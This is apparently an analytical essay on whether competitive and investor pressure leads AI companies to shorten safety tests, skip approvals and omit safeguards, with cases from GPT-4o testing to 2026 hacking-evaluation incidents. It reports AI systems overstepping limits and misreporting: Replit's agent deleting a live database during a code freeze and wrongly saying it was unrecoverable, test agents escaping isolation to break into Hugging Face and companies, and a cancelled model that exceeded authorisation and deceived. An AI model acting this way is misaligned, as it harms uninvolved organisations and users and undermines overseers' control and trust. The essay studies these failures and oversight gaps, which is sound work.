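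The people at risk differ too. Workers can quit or ask for more pay, whereas someone harmed by another person's use of an AI model may never have dealt with its developer. Nursing home patients are a better comparison in one respect, because they, like AI users, can rarely judge the quality of what they are getting.

AI researchers also lack the kind of records that made these studies possible. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.3 accidents a year each, and with 30 years of data she could only just detect the effect of profits across the whole group. Earlier studies with less data had mostly found no effect. A handful of AI developers, each releasing a few major models a year, could be taking considerably more risk under financial pressure without a detectable rise in serious accidents.

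## Shortened tests and missed approvals at AI companies

There are so few accidents to count that the best evidence about AI developers comes from particular launches that insiders, reporters or courts have described. These accounts usually show which step the company was expected to take and roughly what happened to that step. The reason is harder to establish, and the companies dispute several of the accounts.

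### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before release. Late that year Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to the article, which the NZ Herald republished, he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

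Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India said a chatbot called Sydney had described them as "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not authenticate the chatbot's replies, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test in India.

When Kokotajlo spoke out, Microsoft denied that it had skipped an approval. Its spokesman said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this disputed episode was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

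TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises a second account, by the journalist Keach Hagey. She reported that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors about the Indian test and had wrongly said that the joint board had given safety approval to three GPT-4 enhancements. According to Hagey, the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey's account supports Kokotajlo's, though both may come from the same few people inside OpenAI.

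Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and invested another $10 billion in 2023, but there is no sign that it used its stake to demand anything. It seems to have acted as a company trying to improve its search engine. There is clearer evidence of its rivalry with Google. When the new Bing launched in February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". OpenAI may have been more cautious than Microsoft. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing.

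Microsoft also had an argument for releasing early. One of its vice presidents, Yusuf Mehdi, said that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab and that a company has to test it with people, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He has a point, since some failures only appear once many people use a system. That supports running a public trial, but it doesn't justify skipping the safety board's approval.

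OpenAI's directors had other complaints about what they were told. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. OpenAI has pointed to a law firm's review, which concluded that the board did not fire Altman in 2023 over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

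In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. An expert on nonprofit governance testified that no board should accept such conduct, but the lawyer had asked him to assume the allegations were true, according to Piedmont Exedra. Natasha McCauley, who had voted to fire Altman, testified that she had believed OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. Such resistance depended on managers keeping the board informed, because directors cannot insist on an approval they don't know is missing.

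### One week to test GPT-4o

In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, under which it would test new models for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was an early trial of this process. Two months later The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date. The tests took about a week, and employees said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

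A representative of the testing team conceded that this was not the best way to do it, but said the team had completed its work with the full support of top executives. They had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners.

OpenAI therefore shortened this test but did not skip it. The fallback would have made it easier to act on a bad result, but only if a week was long enough to find the problem. OpenAI published its full safety report in August, almost three months after the launch, and rated the model's overall risk as medium, which the framework allowed. A longer test might well have led to the same decision.

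There is good evidence that competition with Google influenced GPT-4o's launch date. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch the model before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after the launch. No comparable report connects the date to an investor. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on controlling future, more powerful AI, resigned that week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". He was criticizing the company in general, and he did not lead the team that tested GPT-4o.

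### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Several people blamed competition for the shorter tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping people make biological weapons.

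The Financial Times also described two gaps in testing that have little to do with speed. OpenAI had said it would give models extra training on specialised material to see how dangerous a determined user could make them, but it had done this only to a limited extent and with older models. Some tests used an earlier version of a model than the one the public received.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster, that its methods were the best available, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. Its head of safety systems said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation could well explain part of the change, because a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. But it is less able to replace people who spend two months trying things nobody had thought of, and it does not explain why OpenAI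 limited the extra training.

OpenAI had just announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank. Part of SoftBank's money depended on OpenAI changing its legal structure by the end of the year. This public condition gave SoftBank leverage over the company, but it concerned ownership, not the date of any release.

OpenAI's testing can still stop work on a model. In August 2026, the company paused its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the highest risk rating in the company's framework for its hacking ability. Some business customers lost access in the middle of a task, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026).

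### Late and missing safety reports

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, that describes the tests they ran and what they found. If they don't publish one, they may still have run the tests, but outsiders have little way to find out. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI committed to being more open about how they assess severe risks.

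Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, a Google product head, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. She also said Google was releasing models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. Her remark links the faster releases to competition, but it doesn't show that competition delayed the card. Google now seems to publish more at launch. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks.

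OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, or one of the most capable. A developer that decides for itself which models count as frontier, experimental or final can delay a report without technically breaking its promise to publish one.

xAI went further when it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It called the model the most intelligent in the world but published no safety report, and it had already missed its own deadline for completing a safety framework. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. They worked for competitors, though the missing document was easy for anyone to check. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. It published a model card and a finished framework on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

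Nothing public shows whether investors or rivals caused the delay. At the 2026 trial, a lawyer asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he said it creates "some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI, but he was speaking about for-profit companies in general. xAI now issues these reports, although Musk testified that he did not know what "safety cards" were, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

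In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Mint's *Microsoft says regulatory oversight of AI essential* reported that a US executive order the following month also sought early access for the government. Microsoft described its agreements as collaboration on tests and research, and the testers have no stated power to block a release.

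### When a rival drops its safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for what they may do if a competitor is less careful. The rules have changed over time.

| Safety framework | Situation | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments |
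| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
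| Anthropic, February 2026 | Competitors carry on without strong safeguards | Continue development | Match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

The last row follows Time magazine's description of the policy. Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic had promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards ready. The October 2024 exception weakened that promise, but Anthropic could use the exception only after a rival approached a specific threshold. In the 2026 version, Anthropic treats careless competitors as normal. It separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

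OpenAI justifies its clause by arguing that a rival's dangerous release would raise risk worldwide and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Voss reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competitive pressure and the flexibility the company needed to remain viable. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and denied that the change was a U-turn.

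The argument is strongest when one source is enough to cause the harm. If a competitor's model already gives anyone good instructions for making a weapon, a second model that refuses protects few people. The argument is weaker for accidents, because each careless developer adds to the risk. If one company's system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second system with the same, independent chance raises the total to almost 4 percent. In Gan's model, too, a catastrophe becomes less likely even if only one developer slows down.

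OpenAI's conditions place some limits on the company, because it must announce an adjustment and argue that it adds no meaningful risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards.

Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence about motive, because a senior executive gave competition as a reason for weakening a safety promise, but it does not show that Anthropic then tested any model less. The link to investors is circumstantial. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier, so it already had the money, though it would need more. Voss places the revision alongside Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but that dispute was about military uses of its technology, and the overlap in time is not evidence that one caused the other.

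Overconfidence could lead to similar decisions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists pressures that distort AI developers' choices, including a race for market share and the optimism common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. An executive who overestimates how careful the company is could sincerely conclude that the world is safer if the company keeps up with its competitors.

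### Outside testers in 2026

In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit, so they could lose some of the little time they had.

Safety testing has also become harder. Large tests use more computing power, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a company had asked his firm for a harder version of a hacking test in which models have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also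 bid.

OpenAI's 2025 explanation that automation saves time does not fit these complaints well, because automated tests need a lot of access to the model, which the testers lacked. A developer could relax the usage limit without delaying a launch, though it would give up computing power it might otherwise sell. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, attributed both the short testing windows and the limited access to testers' need to stay on good terms with companies, which let them in voluntarily.

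Marius Hobbhahn, who heads another evaluator, Apollo Research, thinks testing should not concentrate on the days before a launch, because a model could already do harm during training or while a company uses it internally. If outsiders tested models throughout development, a short final check would matter less. Some evaluators now have staff embedded in the companies.

### Frimpong's four companies

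Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looks for a common pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" for cases in which a company has a real system of ethical review that has little practical effect on its decisions. He distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show. He proposes five mechanisms:

- Reviewers can raise a concern but cannot delay or change a release.
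- Faster development leaves less time for tests and discussion.
- Managers put speed and market position ahead of objections.
- Engineering, legal, policy and product teams share responsibility, so nobody clearly answers for the decision.
- The company has visible principles and committees, but they lack authority.

The first and last mechanisms overlap considerably. The reported events in India would fit the first, since the safety board seems to have had no way to make Microsoft stop. The GPT-4o case fits the second. Frimpong concludes that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited influence, and that competition added to the strain. He recommends minimum testing periods and reviewers who can delay a release.

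His evidence consists of company documents, press reports and academic work, all of which he coded himself. He acknowledges that these sources cannot reveal confidential discussions or a company's intentions, and that another researcher might have emphasised different events. A larger problem is that he picked companies that faced strong competition and had documented controversies, so the study has no companies with less competition or without controversies for comparison. It can illustrate how competition might weaken a review, but it cannot show whether reviews are weaker where competition is stronger.

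Some of the cases also fit the explanation poorly. Google's dispute with the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru took place in 2020, two years before ChatGPT started the current race. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company called her departure a resignation. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet he counts the company as evidence that mature review systems are also at risk. Little visible conflict could equally mean that the reviews worked.

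Rumman Chowdhury, who led an ethics team at Twitter, agrees that authority matters. She told the Hindustan Times (*World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*) that her team was part of the main product's engineering side, whereas a policy or research team has to wait to be invited to product meetings. Her team was still dissolved after Musk bought the company. This is a clearer case of an owner's influence than anything in Frimpong's study, although a buyer with full control has far more power than a venture investor.

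### Tests that never make the news

Reporters have little to write about when a company finishes its tests and releases a model on schedule. Most known cases come from people unhappy enough to speak, from lawsuits, or from missing documents that anyone could notice.

Many of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its launch called OpenAI's assessment rigorous, according to the Financial Times (2023), and some saw the model's answers become considerably safer during the tests. Most of the OpenAI testers whom Sherwood News interviewed in 2024 also found the process robust. OpenAI had chosen these testers and could decide whether to invite them back, so they are not a random sample.

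Shortcuts can also stay secret if former employees are afraid to speak. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting about $1.7 million at risk, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the clause in 2024 and said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but some former employees may have kept quiet before then.

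The number of news stories is therefore a poor guide to the number of shortcuts. Five stories could mean five shortcuts if the press reports all of them, or about fifty if it reports one in ten. There is also no public list of the releases for which companies completed every planned step, so it is impossible to calculate how often they skip one.

The length of a test is also a poor measure, as Microsoft's system for cutting test runs showed. Better tools, more staff or results from earlier versions of the same model could let a company finish in three days what used to take three weeks. To tell whether a company worked faster or skipped work, one would need to know which tests it had planned, which it ran on the final version, how many hours people spent looking for new problems, and whether anyone was refused more time.

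## Missing access checks in products and test environments

A missing access check can go unnoticed for months because a product may work well without it, whereas testers at least know when a company shortens a test.

### How a product works without its lock

Suppose an online to-do list keeps everyone's tasks in one database table, with one task per row and a column for the owner's account number. A row-level security rule makes the database return only the rows whose account number matches that of the user making the request. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), a notice named after a software flaw's catalogue number, gives almost the same rule as an example.

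In many simple web applications, the page in the user's browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that this key is safe to publish if access rules are in place, because it then does little more than identify the project. Without those rules, anyone with the key can access the whole database.

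If a developer forgets the database rule that limits users to their own tasks, the page still requests only the logged-in user's tasks, so nothing looks wrong. The fault shows up only when somebody sends the database a request that the page would never send, such as one for every row. A developer trying out the product as an ordinary user won't do that. Users notice a rule that is too strict at once because they can't see their own tasks, and their complaints push developers towards looser rules.

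### Applications built with Lovable

Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people build web applications by describing what they want to an AI model. In March 2025 Matt Palmer and Kody Low, who worked for its competitor Replit, found that a Lovable-built site exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. They then scanned the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that 170 of the projects, or 10.3 percent, had inadequate access rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The scan did not look behind login pages, so it may have missed some faults. It may also have counted some tables that held nothing private.

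Palmer reported the flaw to Lovable on 21 March, and the company confirmed receiving his email three days later. On 24 April Lovable released a security scan that checked whether a project had any rule, but not whether the rule was correct. A month later Palmer could still read and change records on a site that a Lovable employee maintained, and he published the flaw on 29 May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's catalogue, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The entry also includes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application.

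Many of those customers probably didn't know about row-level security. The leaked phone numbers belonged to people who may never have heard of Lovable. The immediate cause may have been a default setting. The database service Supabase turns row-level security on for tables created in its visual editor, but developers have to turn it on themselves for tables they create with code, as an AI tool presumably does.

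Lovable meets some of the four conditions for blaming investor pressure. It knew about the problem from late March, and safer defaults would probably have been a small burden compared with the possible harm. Lovable disputes that the missing step was its responsibility. No public evidence shows that its investors influenced its response, and a small team struggling with fast growth might have responded just as slowly without investor pressure. Palmer's employer stood to gain from Lovable's embarrassment, but an engineer at the software company Palantir found the same flaw independently.

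### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

The code freeze was only an instruction, whereas an access check would have stopped the agent from altering the live database, whatever Lemkin had told it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and that weekend the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its tools for restoring data and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. NDTV reports that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

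Replit started adding the missing safeguard within days, so it probably didn't take much work. Even so, the public record fits an oversight at least as well as a deliberate decision to launch without it, and it shows no link to investors.

### Moltbook's three-hour repair

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted a lot of attention in late January 2026. Its founder said that he had not written "a single line of code" for it and that AI had built it from his plans. The security company Wiz found within minutes that its database had no rules restricting access to individual rows. Anyone could obtain 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private conversations, and 1.5 million tokens that could each be used to take over an agent's account. Some of the messages contained keys to OpenAI's services, so the fault could also have cost users money there.

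Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last known vulnerability a little over three hours later. The first fix stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables but still let them edit posts, and the researchers kept finding more exposed tables.

The rules took so little time to add that saving money can hardly explain why they were missing. The founder's quick response suggests that he hadn't known about the problem, which would make the omission an error under the second condition. Wiz's account mentions no investor, so any hurry to launch seems to have been his own.

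### Approval prompts that nobody reads

A coding agent can also ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's Claude Code originally did this by default before every command and every file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a long task and walk away. Some developers turned the prompts off. Others stopped reading them carefully, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

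Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Later that year, in August, the company put the figure at 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

A high acceptance rate could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

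The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Ignoring permission prompts can be a reasonable choice for an individual. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 15 seconds, a user spends more than eight hours reading for each dangerous command they catch. That time is worth spending to protect a customer database, but not a scratch file. The same user may work with both in one afternoon, though, and a habit of ignoring prompts formed on scratch files carries over to the database. The user also gets all the saved time, while customers may bear part of the damage.

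Replacing the prompts with an automated check may have helped both sales and safety. Anthropic says business users of the check submit about 25 percent more code changes, though the users who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check let 17 percent of the actions through. Anthropic said at the time that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

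The pressure to drop permission prompts seems to come mostly from the people who have to click on them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at one customer who hated watching for prompts, although their company considered skipping them outright too dangerous. An investor who wanted faster work would also have pushed to drop the prompts, but the users' annoyance is enough to explain what they did.

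### When models under test reached real companies

Developers test how well a model can hack by having it attack a simulated company network. They usually turn off the safeguards that make a released model refuse such requests, because they would learn little about the model's abilities if it refused. Turning off the safeguards is reasonable, but it leaves the isolation of the test machines as the main protection for everyone else. In 2026 that isolation failed or was missing at several organisations. The table draws on their statements and on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

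| Organisation | What its tests reached | State of the safeguards | Disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and a few accounts at other services | Isolation failed, no monitoring of the models' reasoning | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and others in a fourth incident | Internet access open by mistake | 30 July and September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Live internet services | Internet access open on purpose | 4 August |
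| Meta | One organisation | Internet access open by mistake | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | Internet access open by mistake | 18 September |

The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in the tests and had not agreed to the risk.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. More than 1,000 agents had escaped their isolation over several months, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), an NPR report. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it uses for released models because the test was meant to measure hacking ability.

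OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this software monitored many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version of the software on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

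In late May, one team had already seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July.

OpenAI knew that it had turned off the usual safeguards. It had a good reason to turn off the model's refusals, but leaving out the monitoring is harder to justify, because an alarm that only notifies staff would not have made the model look less capable. Monitoring uses computing power, and someone may have decided that it wasn't worth the expense, or may never have extended it to these tests. OpenAI hasn't published who made that decision or why.

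After the incident, OpenAI said that it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". This statement doesn't show that OpenAI had left out those controls earlier to work faster. The company now requires monitoring whenever its more powerful models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

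*How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares that summer. Researchers told NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing. Both are good reasons to look for a financial cause, but neither report identifies an investor's demand or a deadline that led anyone to leave the monitoring off. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called missing internal safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name a case.

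### One supplier's mistake

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking abilities for AI developers. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar incident in Irregular's tests, separate from the one at Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular gave models internet access, although Anthropic had told them they had none. Anthropic says that carefully checking the connection beforehand or monitoring the tests live could have exposed the problem sooner. In the worst incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

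Anthropic found those three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, and it suspended all its hacking tests on the day it saw the first signs. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgment in September because the models had acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

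Reuters (2026) reported that Meta also blamed Irregular's configuration, and Fortune (2026) confirmed the incident with the company. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during tests. A full answer would help show whether anyone at Meta knowingly accepted the risk.

Google's model, Gemini, entered three companies' systems in May and stopped by itself each time, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google thought no announcement was necessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. The model's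 restraint may have worked, but the isolation had already failed. Google did not choose to leave the connection open, but it did choose to stay silent, and a company can have many reasons besides its share price to avoid bad publicity.

Nobody at Anthropic, Meta or Google is known to have realised the internet was available. On present evidence, all three cases are errors under the second condition, and none has a proven link to investors.

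Haste might still have contributed, because a developer hurrying to beat a rival could leave a supplier too little time to check its settings. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which involve at least thousands of simulations. But Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, and the problem came to light only in July. A rushed week cannot explain why nobody caught a mistake that persisted or recurred over about six months.

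Irregular attributes one part of the problem, a fictional target that shared its name with a real website, to "human oversight". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says the company implies three different causes for the shared name without saying which one applied. The company's account also gives no total number of incidents.

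The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is a useful comparison because it has no shareholders and nothing to sell. It deliberately gave a model internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This kind of failure can therefore happen without investor pressure, although a public tester may also have to hurry to finish before a company's launch. The institute said it found no harm. It published the number of incidents, when it detected them and which models were involved, and promised an independent review. Anthropic, which does have investors, also published a detailed account and agreed to an outside investigation by METR, so openness after an incident doesn't depend only on who owns the organisation.

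## What delays and failures have cost

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed or cancelled work for safety reasons, and Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. Those accounts allow a rough estimate of what caution costs a leading developer, which can be compared with what companies have paid after skipping a safety test or permission check. The estimates depend heavily on assumptions, and most of the facts come from the companies themselves.

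### A cancelled model and a postponed listing

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled it after internal tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not meet the company's standard for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them clearly what it had done. The model also behaved deceptively more often than the earlier model.

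By cancelling the model, OpenAI lost any extra sales it would have brought before a successor arrived. That gap was probably a matter of weeks, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Some of the lost sales may not have been worth much, because customers soon get annoyed with an agent that misreports its work. Tsoy's model implies that companies have good commercial reasons to fix faults like this one. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a fault that harmed only people who weren't its customers.

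Postponing its stock market listing probably cost OpenAI little. Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) reports that Altman called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public, because the company had so much to do on safety. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees a month earlier that it would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility. OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait too, because it wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

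### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions). Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

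Anthropic also moved technical staff to safety and security projects and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Amodei described the resulting delays as costly but does not seem to have given a figure.

Anthropic had already disclosed part of the announcement in its prospectus of 26 October, where it said it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its models from theft, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported at the time. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors, because pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

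Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing finished products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before the listing. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

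An earlier delay, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, may well have cost more. A finished model can earn money at once, while one that has not started training is still months from its first customer. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He has also said that Anthropic gave up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

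Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait should delay progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20 percent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait would set them back by 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, each wait would set them back by a week.

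### What six weeks might be worth

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express. As an illustration, suppose that new models produced all of this growth, that revenue would keep rising by the same $5.40 billion every quarter, and that the delay shifts the whole path by six weeks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so each later quarter would bring in less by

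*$5.40 billion × 6 / 13 = about $2.5 billion*

Other assumptions give very different results. In the table, the fourth quarter is the first one affected, but a delay to pretraining would reach customers later.

| Assumptions | Revenue lost in the first quarter affected |
|---|---|
| New models produce all growth, which stays at $5.40 billion a quarter; release slips six weeks | $2.5 billion |
| The same, but revenue keeps growing by 47 percent a quarter | $4.0 billion |
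| New models produce half the growth, which stays at $5.40 billion a quarter; release slips three weeks | $0.6 billion |

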